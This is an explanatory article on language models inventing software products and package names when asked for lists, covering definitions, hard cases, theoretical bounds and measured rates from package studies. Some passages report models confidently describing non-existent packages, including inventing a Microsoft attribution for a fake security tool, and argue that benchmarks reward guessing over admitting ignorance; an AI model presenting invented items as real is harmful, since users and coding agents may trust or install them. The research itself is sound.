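# Invented software products in lists written by language models, and checking them with web search

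## What a hallucinated catalog entry is

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can list software products on request, and some of the products they list do not exist. A technician who asks for widely used radiology viewers, the programs in which doctors look at X-rays and CT scans, might receive this answer:

- 3D Slicer
- RadiAnt DICOM Viewer
- VoxelLume Viewer
- OsiriX

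Three of the four products are real. VoxelLume Viewer was made up for this example, but nothing in the list shows that it is fake. It has a plausible name and appears alongside real products.

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) documents a case involving Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model was asked for packages (ready-made code that programmers install by name) in the programming language Python that work with the tools of ECMWF, a European weather-forecasting centre. It listed real packages, such as cffi and iris, alongside ecmwfr and pyeawr, which do not exist in Python. So the model had some knowledge of the field but could not reliably tell real packages from names that merely fit the request.

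A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of picking the token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while the paper's baseline settings draw at random from the fifty most probable. Either way, the model produces a product's name from patterns in its training text, without checking a list of products. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of securehashlib, a plausible name for a Python package that stores passwords safely, but no such package exists.

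Asking a model to list the members of a category is *enumeration*. A *catalog entry* is one named product in a list that somebody means to use as data, with or without attributes such as the maker or the operating system. Dataset builders use enumeration on a large scale. For *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) needed software for training and testing AI agents that operate a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard. They had a model name the kinds of software that 894 US occupations use, then list widely used products of each kind. This produced a catalog of about 16,600 products in about 1,400 categories, from which they chose 200 to set up. A company that asks a chatbot for a shortlist of payroll systems is doing the same thing on a small scale. Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, enumerate without being asked, because they have to choose packages for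 each program they write.

An invented entry wastes some of the buyer's time, and a coding agent may try to install the invented package. The damage would be less visible in the catalog of Aggarwal and colleagues. They divided the economic output of each occupation among the products it uses, with shares that add up to one within each category, so any share assigned to an invented product would reduce the shares of the real ones.

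### Hallucination and its yardstick

A hallucination generally means fluent but unsupported text from a model, though researchers disagree about what should count as support. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that every definition assumes a reference "world" for checking the model's output and a rule for handling conflicts. They argue that anyone who measures hallucination should state which world they use.

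One possible standard for judging a hallucination is the text the model was trained on. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or with what the user has supplied, and they distinguish it from factual error. Their example is a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names the 2021 Tokyo games as the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is wrong, but by their definition it is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. They have good reason to make this distinction, since the truth about the world can be hard to establish and even controversial, whereas the training data are fixed.

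That yardstick suits the study of models better than the use of their lists. Knowing that the training data once mentioned a program is little help to someone who wants to install it, and outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data. For a catalog, the reference world has to be the software that people and companies have made. The objection of Bang and colleagues still stands, though, and the hard cases below arise largely from using the real world as the yardstick.

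A *hallucinated entry* is a catalog entry with a name that the model produced and that belongs to no real product.

The requirement that the model produced the name excludes a large class of experiments. Krishna and colleagues distinguish *natural* hallucination, in which the model comes up with a non-existent package unprompted, from *induced* hallucination, in which the user asks for a non-existent package by name and the model responds as if it were real. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes an induced case in which a user in a hurry asks for help with dotenv-vault-lite, a package that does not exist in npm, the JavaScript package registry. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models in the study treated the package as real when given the same request. Bang and colleagues likewise ask models to describe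 a printer from JetPrintIMIO, a brand that does not exist. When a user asks for a list, however, the user names only a category and the model supplies all the names, so induced cases are weak evidence of how many inventions a list will contain. They are more relevant to how a model describes an invented name and whether it can recognize one that someone else supplies.

### Three questions about an entry

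The second half of the definition, that no real product corresponds to the entry, becomes clearer if we ask three questions about it in order.

A *registry lookup*, a direct query to an official list of names, quickly settles whether a package with a given name exists. Krishna and colleagues counted 604,814 names in the Python registry PyPI at the end of January 2025. Desktop and business software has no such list. Much of the research on invented software names concerns packages, and its results are clean because researchers can check each name against a registry.

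A name can belong to a real package that isn't the one meant. Krishna and colleagues point to a package named langchain in the registry for the language Ruby. It appears to have no connection with the official LangChain project, whose Ruby package is named langchainrb, so a lookup of "langchain" finds the wrong package. The Llama answer has a similar problem, because ecmwfr is a real package for the language R and is an invention only as an answer to a question about Python. *PackMonitor* (2026) counts such cases as package hallucinations, which it defines to include names that are "non-existent or ecosystem-incompatible". In a catalog, the category and attributes have to show which product an entry refers to. If the entry is only a name, the reader has just the category to go by.

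*Is it available now?* A model may list a product that its maker has withdrawn, because the training text still describes it. A product counts as available here if its maker still offers it to somebody, even if not everyone can get it. Aggarwal and colleagues tested access separately from existence. In their catalog, 8,591 products failed the access test, 4,651 of them because they require an account with an organization. Typical examples are hospital record systems, which are real and current but which outsiders cannot open.

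An entry is hallucinated if nothing has the name it gives. It is also hallucinated if something has that name but is not the product described, and no other product fits the description. An entry for a real product that has since been withdrawn is out of date, which is a separate fault.

### Hard cases

The table applies the three questions to cases in which an entry is faulty, or looks faulty, for different reasons.

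| Case | Does anything bear this name? | Is it the thing meant? | Is it available now? | Hallucinated entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented product: VoxelLume Viewer | No | No such thing | No | Yes |
| Invented viewer whose name an unrelated product happens to bear | Yes | No, and nothing else fits | Irrelevant | Yes |
| Discontinued product: Picasa, Google's photo organizer | Yes | Yes | No, since 2016 | No: out of date |
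| Renamed product: Azure Active Directory | Formerly | Yes | Yes, as Microsoft Entra ID | No: old name |
| Feature of a larger suite: Power Query, in Excel | Yes | Yes, though not a separate product | Yes, inside the suite | No: wrong level |
| In-house software with no public page | Yes, but outsiders cannot tell | Only insiders can say | Inside one organization | No, but it looks like one |
| Wrong maker: Slack, listed under Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: wrong attribute |
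| Wrong category: Photoshop under spreadsheets | Yes | Right product, wrong shelf | Yes | No: misfiled |
| Two products with one name: langchain for Ruby | Yes | Not if the entry means the official project | Yes | No: points to the wrong product |

Most of these entries can be corrected, but an invented product's entry can't because the product doesn't exist. A misfiled product should move to another category, and a renamed one should merge with its current name. Whether a discontinued product should stay depends on how the list is used. Someone who has to install the product will want it removed, while someone studying old file formats may not.

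Entries that name the wrong maker need particular care, because a harmless error looks exactly like a harmful one. "Slack, Microsoft" is a real product listed with the wrong company. In *Refusing the Impossible*, MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest hallucination rate in the study, described a non-existent package, @secure-io/sanitize, as a lightweight tool from Microsoft. The package was supposed to clean user input on websites, a job that security depends on. According to the paper, the invented attribution removes the reader's reason to check. A well-known name in the maker column is no evidence that a product exists, at least when the same model filled in both columns.

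Renaming can cause a less obvious error, in which one product occupies two rows. Aggarwal and colleagues removed duplicates within each category by fuzzy matching, which merges names with similar spellings. This works for "MS Excel" and "Microsoft Excel", but it would probably not merge Azure Active Directory with Microsoft Entra ID, because the two names share almost no letter sequences. Both could stay in the catalog unless the overlap showed up in the alternative names that the model supplied. Fuzzy matching could also merge two distinct products with nearly the same name.

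The misfiled Photoshop is their own example. They had a model remove products that did not belong in each category, in a separate pass from the one that checked whether products existed. Separating the two is sensible, because a single pass that removed "wrong" entries would leave no way to tell how many were invented.

In-house software is the only case in which a product can exist but even the best outside check may never confirm it. If a hospital's own scheduling program has left no public trace, no search will find it. This is less of a problem for model-written catalogs, because a model can only have learned the name from text, perhaps a job advertisement or a conference talk, and a search may well find that text. If a name has no trace anywhere, it is more likely that the model invented it, or that it matches a real product by coincidence, than that the model knew of the product.

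### How the definition changes the count

*Prevalence* is the share of hallucinated entries in a list before anyone checks it. It depends heavily on which of the cases above a researcher counts as non-existent. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from software packages.

Python comes with built-in modules, such as os and math, that the package registry PyPI does not list. Earlier evaluations checked a model's suggestions against the registry alone, so they counted these modules as inventions. Djire and colleagues measured the effect by testing eight small models under baseline settings on requests for useful packages. When they used the registry alone, 32.3 percent of the Python names counted as inventions. When they added the built-in modules to the list of real names, the figure fell to 24.7 percent. The difference was about 6,000 of some 80,000 Python names, or nearly a quarter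 of the apparent inventions. In Ruby the figure fell less, from 40.4 to 38.2 percent.

The choice of measure can also change which method looks best. On the registry-only count for Python, greedy decoding did better than a method in which the model revises its own answer, with 27.4 percent against 28.4. After the correction, the order reversed, with greedy decoding at 19.3 percent and self-revision at 19.0, although that gap is smaller than the variation between runs.

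Like a feature of a software suite, a built-in module is real and usable but has no entry of its own in the obvious place to look. The same mechanism causes errors with products, though not necessarily errors of the same size. They are harder to correct for products because nobody maintains a list of the features in every commercial suite comparable to Python's complete list of built-in modules.

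Studies also disagree about packages registered after a model was trained. Krishna and colleagues count a package as hallucinated if it is missing from the registry or was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. (Where the cutoff is unknown, they use a date 90 days before the model was first published.) The model cannot have learned of a package that did not yet exist, so any match is either luck or the result of someone registering the name because models kept inventing it. Djire and colleagues compare names with the registries as they stood on March 4, 2026, regardless of when each package was registered. The same answer from the same model, naming a package first registered in 2025, could therefore count as hallucinated in one study and real in the other. The date rule is better for judging whether the model invented a name, but it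 requires a reliable first date for every name. Registries record these dates, but makers of commercial software often don't.

In a product catalog, the definition of a hallucinated entry also depends on whether the product is available now. Aggarwal and colleagues removed whatever did not correspond to "real, currently-available software", and they describe the removed entries as hallucinations. This rule would remove the discontinued Picasa as well as the invented VoxelLume Viewer, which is reasonable for people who intend to install the software. But a count of removals would include both kinds of product, so it could not measure how often the model made things up.

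Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, use a test that errs in the other direction. To get names of things that do not exist, they generated 109,573 candidates by recombining parts of real medical, scientific and legal terms and real names of events, places and creative works. They searched for each one in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and treated a name as non-existent if it had no exact match in any of four styles of capitalization. Under this rule, a discontinued product counts as existing because old reviews and manuals still mention it, while a product from 2025 counts as non-existent because the collection stops in 2023.

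The rule also depends on how many matches count as proof of existence. Jung and Gonen discarded 31,001 candidates that appeared in the collection, but 5,297 of these appeared only once or twice and would have counted as non-existent if three matches had been required. Their follow-up checks on 2,260 of the names they kept show how often exact matching misses a name that exists. A model with access to Google Search flagged 104 of them, or 4.6 percent, as existing. For 156, or 6.9 percent, the collection contained a variant wording, although some of the variants they inspected named something else. Leaving these names out did not change their findings about models. Exact matching would probably miss more in a product catalog, because Jung and Gonen built their names to be absent, while most catalog entries are real products that go by several names, with and without the maker, the edition or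 the version number.

These rules all require a yes or a no, but Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) allowed a third answer in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*. They had GPT-4o-mini generate statements about 2.9 million named things, including people, films, companies and video games. For a sample of 1,000, they fetched five web search results each and had a second model judge whether the results supported the thing's existence. The second model rated 74 percent "verifiable", 9 percent "plausible" and 17 percent "unverifiable". They also looked for matches in Wikidata, a large public database that volunteers maintain, and found none for 63 percent.

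The share of non-existent things in the same collection is therefore 17, 26 or 63 percent, depending on the rule. The highest figure clearly overestimates invention. Among the things the model reached last, about 70 percent were verifiable on the web but only a little over 20 percent were in Wikidata, so absence from Wikidata mostly reflects the limits of the database. The lowest figure also counts some real things as non-existent, because "unverifiable" includes real things that do not appear in five search results. None of the three figures can serve as an estimate for software, because Hu and colleagues do not report software separately and found that verifiability varies widely between kinds of things.

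The middle answer, "plausible", is still useful. If 9 percent of a catalog of 16,600 products were only plausible, about 1,500 entries would be in doubt. A yes-or-no rule would have to either keep them, including some invented products, or drop them and lose real products that few people write about. If the catalog marks these entries as doubtful, its users can decide whether to keep them based on what they need. A coding agent that installs software unattended should skip them, while a buyer with a shortlist of five can call the maker to check.

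## Why models invent products when asked for a list

Several mechanisms could lead a model to put an invented product in a list. One is that many facts are rare in the training text, and computer scientists have proved that this must lead to errors under certain assumptions. They have measured other mechanisms in experiments with films, songs, trivia and biographies. None of these experiments involved lists of software products, so applying their findings to such lists is an inference.

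### Products that the training text mentions once

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the program learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, producing a *base model*. *Post-training* then turns the base model into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, under some conditions, a base model must produce falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true.

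The argument concerns facts that no rule can predict. A program can learn a rule for telling that 572 is smaller than 120,523, but it can't use a rule to work out that a viewer named RadiAnt exists and one named VoxelLume does not.

Suppose the training text contains a million mentions of specialist software, and 50,000 of them, or 5 percent, name a product that appears nowhere else in the text. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next mention in new text then has roughly a 5 percent chance of naming a product that the training text lacks. A good predictor therefore reserves about 5 percent of its probability for unfamiliar names. It has no way to separate real unfamiliar names from false ones, however, so if plausible false names vastly outnumber real ones, nearly all of that 5 percent goes to false names. When the same program generates text, about one product mention in twenty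 will be invented.

The theorem makes this precise. For at least 99 percent of possible training collections,

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact, and S is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. F is the number of true statements of the kind in question, and H is the number of plausible false ones. M measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in real text.

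If the example has 100,000 real products and 10 billion plausible false names, the last two terms are 0.3 and 0.7 percent. A perfectly calibrated model would then invent at least 4 percent of the products it mentions. With only 10,000 mentions, the last term alone would be 7 percent and the bound would be useless.

The proof also assumes that unseen statements are all about equally likely to be true. Product names fit this assumption poorly, since an unfamiliar name that begins with "Adobe" is probably more likely to be real than a random one. Kalai and Vempala have a version that tolerates limited differences, but its bound is weaker. *Innovation* (2026) restates the result and notes that one form of it needs a further assumption about how often unseen facts occur. Without that assumption, the error term grows with the amount of training text until the bound guarantees nothing.

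The bound is only a minimum and predicts the actual rate of hallucination poorly. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) explored turning it into an equation with fixed weights for one-off facts and miscalibration, but the weights that fit varied greatly with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. They also proved that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the share of facts that appear only once, so this argument does not imply a much higher rate.

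Neither theorem fits a request for a list. The 2025 version assumes that each question has one correct answer, but a request for radiology viewers has many. The 2023 version counts mentions in freely generated text, not answers to questions. A popular product can appear thousands of times in such text, but a list should name it only once.

This difference could make a catalog much worse than the bound suggests. In the example, a model that generated a million mentions would include at least 40,000 invented ones. If it spread them evenly over the 10 billion false names, nearly all would be different. Since there are only 100,000 real names to find, more than a quarter of the names left after removing duplicates would be invented. A real model would probably repeat some inventions many times, which would lower the share. Still, a catalog builder who keeps asking for less common products should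 expect the share of invented names to be higher than the rate per mention.

It is also unclear how many products are mentioned only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala argue that most academic references should appear there several times, because authors and indexes publicize them widely. They see no statistical reason why models must invent references, yet models do, and they suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. Software makers also advertise their products, so the argument from rare facts applies best to obscure or very new ones.

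Finally, the theorems concern base models. Post-training can make a model both less calibrated and less prone to invention. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

### Producing names is harder than recognizing them

The 2025 paper derives its bound from a more general result that links a model's answers to its ability to tell valid answers from invalid ones. For products, the link relies on an imaginary test in which half the names are real, drawn in proportion to how often they occur in text, and half are false, drawn at random from all the plausible false names. The test counts a name as "real" if the base model gives it a probability above 1/H, where H is again the number of plausible false names.

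If 10 percent of the false names pass, together they make up more than 10 percent of what the model generates, because each has a probability above 1/H.

Suppose also that the real names below the threshold account for 10 percent of mentions in real text. Names below the threshold then make up about 10 percent of a calibrated model's output. Nearly all of that 10 percent is false names, because the real ones are few and each has a probability of at most 1/H.

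The error rate on the test was 10 percent, but at least about 20 percent of the model's output is false names. In general, the rate of false output is at least twice the error rate on the test, minus a term for miscalibration and a term that is small when false names far outnumber real ones.

This result allows a question to have many correct answers, so it covers lists. But it treats each response as either valid or not, so a list of twenty products with one invention counts as an error, just as a list of twenty inventions does. The bound therefore limits how many lists can be free of inventions, but reveals little about how many of the products in a list are invented. The result also implies that a model that cannot separate real names from false ones must produce false ones, but a model that produces them might still be able to spot them afterwards.

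### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to stop when its knowledge runs out, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can gain a point and cannot lose one, so declining to answer is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth may give partial credit for "I don't know".

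The mathematics here is simple and certain, but the claim that models keep hallucinating because developers pursue high scores is a plausible conjecture about how companies train them. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold and penalize errors accordingly. With a threshold of 90 percent, for example, a model would lose nine points for a wrong answer.

Tests of lists penalize wrong entries, but often too lightly to discourage guessing. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) uses a common measure called F1, which is twice the number of correct entries divided by the combined length of the model's list and the reference list. Suppose ten products belong on the list and a model names ten, four of them correctly. Its score is 8/20, or 0.40. An eleventh entry raises the expected score if it has more than a 20 percent chance of being right, which is half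 the current score. A model aiming for the highest F1 would therefore add a name with a 30 percent chance of being right, even though that name is probably wrong.

### Internal signals for familiar names

A model's internal activity contains some information about whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for this information in small models from Google and Meta. They used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into components that people can often interpret. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

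Some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" component was active on "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", both altered versions of real titles.

These components also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" component, Gemma 2 2B declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. When they strengthened the "known" component, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player it had otherwise declined to answer questions about. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The experiment shows how an unfamiliar name can cause a hallucination if it activates the "known" component by mistake. The model then makes up something plausible instead of declining to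 answer.

A model asked about Wilson Brown can react to the name before answering, but a model asked for a list has to write the names itself. Ferrando and colleagues read the signal at the last token of a name, and by then an invented product is already on the list. The signal that makes a model decline a question may therefore come too late to prevent an invented entry. This is conjecture, because the experiment did not involve lists.

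There is evidence that a model's internal activity can be used to detect inventions as it writes. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B to flag invented people, organizations, dates and citations in long answers. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen invention higher than a randomly chosen real item, so random guessing would get 0.5. The basic classifier reached 0.87, and a version that also made small adjustments to the model reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method based on how much the model's answers vary in meaning. These scores are approximate because another model with web search labeled the items, and a human annotator agreed with its labels in 84 percent of 50 cases.

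Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that such signals mostly show whether a model is drawing on something it has learned, not whether the answer is true. In their example, the training text strongly links Barack Obama to Chicago. A model can use that link to answer correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there.

To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant that the wrong answer depended on a learned association with the subject. On Llama-3-8B, existing detectors had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without such an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors with one, where 0.5 is chance. After being trained to decline, the model refused in 82 percent of the cases without an association and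 33 percent of the cases with one.

Errors based on an association also made up a larger share of the wrong answers for well-known subjects, rising from about 1 percent for the least popular to nearly 30 percent for the most popular. Slack listed under Microsoft looks like an error of this type, since both names are associated with office software. An invented product whose name starts with a famous maker's might be another. If so, the inventions that look most credible to a buyer could also be the hardest to detect by examining the model's internals. This has yet to be shown for products, because Cheang and colleagues tested single facts about named subjects.

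### Names made from common parts

Product names follow patterns, so false ones are easy to form. Many radiology viewers have names that combine an imaging-related word or fragment, such as "Radi", "Dicom" or "Voxel", with a second element and sometimes an ending such as "Viewer" or "Pro". A hundred beginnings, a hundred second elements and five endings give 50,000 possible names, far more than there are radiology viewers. A model that writes one token at a time can choose a likely continuation at every step and still produce a name that no product has.

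Jung and Gonen built their non-existent names this way, for example by joining the recurring pattern "Battle for" to the specific word "Wagner". Two fluent English speakers then rated the invented names and some rare real ones for plausibility and specificity on a five-point scale. The invented names of events, places and works were rated about as plausible as the real ones but less specific. The invented technical terms did not differ significantly from real terms on either measure.

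The experiment measured how convincing people find recombined names, but it did not test whether models invent names by recombination. The invented package names in the previous section, such as securehashlib, fit that explanation, but a model that only partly recalled a real name would also be expected to produce a name made of familiar parts.

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, found that choosing tokens more randomly made a model repeat itself less, but also give fewer correct answers and more invented ones. They suggest that a random draw can skip the first token of a correct answer even when that token is the most probable one. The model then has to complete a name that starts with a different token.

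### Lists that outrun the model's knowledge

Asking for a list adds another problem, because the model has to keep finding names until the list ends. Ivgi and colleagues measured this most clearly. They wrote 95 trivia questions with at most 15 correct answers each and asked models for 25. One prompt introduced a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have only five. They tested openly available models, including Pythia, a family of research models in eight sizes, and several generations of Meta's Llama.

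The models nearly always began with correct answers, then invented some, and finally repeated themselves. This order held for every model and set of questions tested, and was too regular to be chance. Larger models repeated themselves less and invented more. A larger model's list is therefore more useful at the top but harder to check at the bottom, because readers can spot a repeated entry without looking it up, but not an invented one.

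Ivgi and colleagues also asked for lists without specifying a number, so the models could stop at any point. From the smallest to the largest Pythia models, repetitions still fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per list, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The researchers also asked for manga by Haru Tanemura, an artist who does not exist. Inventions made up about 15 percent of the answers from Pythia models with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and more than 30 percent from larger ones. When told to list only facts they were sure of, nearly all the chat versions invented more.

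These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may stop sooner. Llama 3 70B already gave shorter lists than its base version, but it invented about the same share of the facts it gave.

*ListQA* covers newer models but measures how closely their lists match the correct ones. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave 34 models 9,045 questions with three to ten correct answers each, on subjects such as sports, films and politics. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, had an F1 score of 36.5 percent. The score falls when a model leaves out a correct entry as well as when it adds a wrong one, so it doesn't show how many entries were invented. Between three and ten correct answers, the length of the correct list had only a modest effect on the score.

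That does not contradict Ivgi and colleagues, because every list in *ListQA* has enough correct answers to fill it, whereas their trivia prompts asked for more answers than exist. Together, the two studies suggest that a list's length matters mainly in relation to how many correct answers the model can recall. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave some of the models the Wikipedia page with the answers, scores rose by 34 to 65 points, so most of the difficulty was in recalling the facts rather than writing them as a list.

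Accuracy also falls with length in continuous prose, but less sharply. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the share of correct facts in biographies fell from 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500. For descriptions of other subjects, it fell from 98.1 to 96.9 percent.

None of these measurements concerns products. *HALoGEN* (2025) tests models by asking for more items than exist in closed sets, such as the planets and the US states, where anyone can check that the list is complete. Software is harder because nobody knows exactly how many radiology viewers there are, for example, so a list of them has no known end. The catalog of Aggarwal and colleagues averages about twelve products per category. Twelve photo editors are easy to find, but a narrow category may not have twelve widely used products, and inventions seem most likely among the last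 few entries.

### Products newer than the training text

A model leaves out products newer than its training data, but the products it does list may all be real. The risk of invention rises when the request calls for new products, such as the best payroll systems launched this year, because the model then has few or no real names to offer, much as with the manga of Haru Tanemura. No experiment described here tests whether the two cases are alike.

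The effect probably begins before the training data end. A product released a month before they end may appear in only one announcement, while an older one may appear in years of reviews and manuals. Kalai and Vempala make the same exception for academic references, noting that a very recent article may appear only once because nobody has cited it yet.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that every model did better on questions with timeless answers than on questions limited to certain years. They attribute this to how often the training text repeats a fact. But a question about certain years also requires the model to remember dates, so recency may explain only part of the difference. Trials on code repositories also show a gap between old and recent items.

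A model's internal activity can differ for names newer than its training data. Ferrando and colleagues tested their components on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" components were active more often, as expected. But the researchers supplied those titles, and a model writing a list isn't given any new ones. Aggarwal and colleagues asked for widely used products, which favors older software and so probably reduced this kind of invention, but also left out recent releases.

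## How often listed names turn out not to exist

There seems to be no published measurement of how often language models invent commercial software products. The closest evidence is about software packages, whose names researchers can look up in a registry. Other evidence comes from collections of millions of names that researchers got from OpenAI's models, and from a study of engineering tools.

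### Packages recommended by the models of 2024

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on about 19,200 Python programming requests each, and 14 of them on about as many in JavaScript. Half of the requests were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. A model wrote the other half by turning the official descriptions of widely downloaded packages into programming tasks.

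The study collected package names in three ways. It searched the answers for install commands, which appeared in only 7 percent of the output. It showed each piece of code to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code needed. It also repeated the original request and asked which packages would help with it. That last question asks for a list, so this study is more relevant to catalogs than one based only on finished code.

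The researchers compared every name with January 2024 lists of the packages in PyPI and npm. Of 2.23 million names, 440,445 (19.7 percent) were missing from the lists. These included 205,474 different invented names.

Of the 16 models tested, 13 were small ones that anyone can download, so the average mostly reflects them. They invented 21.7 percent of their package names, and the best of them invented 13.6 percent. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, averaged 5.2 percent, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate at 3.59 percent. A year later, in *Package Hallucinations*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) already called the tested models dated.

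Some of their other findings concern the pattern of inventions rather than the rate, and may be less out of date. The researchers took 500 requests that had led to an invented package and sent each one ten more times. In 43 percent of cases the same invented name came back every time, and in 39 percent it never came back. By these figures, repeating each request and keeping only the names that recur would remove many inventions from a catalog but keep the most persistent ones, which would then look more trustworthy than before.

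Few of the invented names were simple misspellings. Of 76,489 invented Python package names, 13.4 percent were one or two characters away from a real package name, while 48.6 percent were at least six away. In 8.7 percent of cases, the name belonged to a real JavaScript package. Only 133 names belonged to packages that had since disappeared from PyPI. Withdrawn products would probably be more common in a commercial catalog, because old reviews and manuals still describe them.

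Models that named a wider range of packages also invented a larger share of them. This is a concern for catalog builders, who want a wide range, although a comparison of 16 models cannot show that breadth itself causes inventions. Raising the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks tokens, also increased the rate of invented packages, but mainly at extreme settings. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose only slightly between temperatures of 0 and 1, but at the maximum of 2 it reached 8.9 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5.

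Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether models recognize their own inventions. They asked four models whether names from the models' own earlier answers, some real and some invented, were valid Python packages. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek answered correctly more than 75 percent of the time. CodeLlama, a model from Meta, called most names valid and missed many inventions.

This ability helped much less in practice. The researchers had two models check their own package names and write a new answer whenever they judged a name invalid, up to five times. The table compares the share of invented names under this method and two others. In one, the researchers added the names of five relevant real packages to each request. In the other, they trained the models further on answers with all invented names removed.

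| Method | DeepSeek 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Model questions its own names | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Real packages added to the request | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three together | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-questioning removed about a fifth of DeepSeek's inventions and almost none of CodeLlama's, perhaps partly because a rewritten answer can contain new inventions. Further training worked best but damaged the models. DeepSeek solved 51.4 percent of a standard set of programming problems before the training and only 25.3 percent afterwards.

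Catalog builders can make little use of the stronger methods. They often rely on a commercial model they cannot retrain, and adding real names to the prompt requires the kind of product list they are trying to make.

### The same requests on newer models

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sent the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and DeepSeek V3.2. The share of package names that were invented ranged from 3.63 percent for Haiku to 5.02 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. The share of answers containing at least one invented name ranged from 2.15 to 3.39 percent. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of such answers, but only because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the requests.

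Earlier versions of the paper gave a range of 4.62 to 6.10 percent. For the version of November 2026, Churilov rechecked every name in the live registries, using two methods per registry on two consecutive days. About a fifth of the apparent inventions were counting errors, and Haiku's total fell from 1,394 to 1,098. The largest group of errors, 189 mentions, came from correct code in which a module's name differs from its package's, as when a program imports cv2 from the package opencv-python. Another 51 mentions referred to packages that had existed all along.

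Even with an official list of names to check against, a careful researcher at first overcounted invented names by about a quarter. Invented commercial products would be harder to count, because commercial products have no registry.

The newer models appear to do about as well as the commercial models of 2024. Haiku nearly matches GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59 percent, and the other four fall between 3.59 percent and the 2024 commercial average of 5.2 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, invented 4.80 percent of its names and no longer lags behind the commercial models. But the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took names only from install commands and import statements, without asking the models to list packages. This produced less than one name per answer, compared with about four per piece of code in the earlier study. Code probably uses familiar packages more often than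 a list of suggestions does, so the newer models might have invented more names if asked for lists.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The requests have been public since January 2025, and if the newer models trained on them, the measured rates are too low. Churilov could also match only about 1,150 common module names to their packages, so some correct but rarer names still count as inventions, which raises the rates.

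In 2024, all 16 models invented more Python packages when asked about subjects popular in 2023 than when asked about older ones. The newer models still show this gap. On the Stack Overflow questions, for example, the rate was 3.10 percent for subjects from 2023 and 2.28 percent for older ones. By 2026, the training text almost certainly covered 2023, so a knowledge cutoff cannot explain the whole gap. The amount of text about a subject may matter more than its date.

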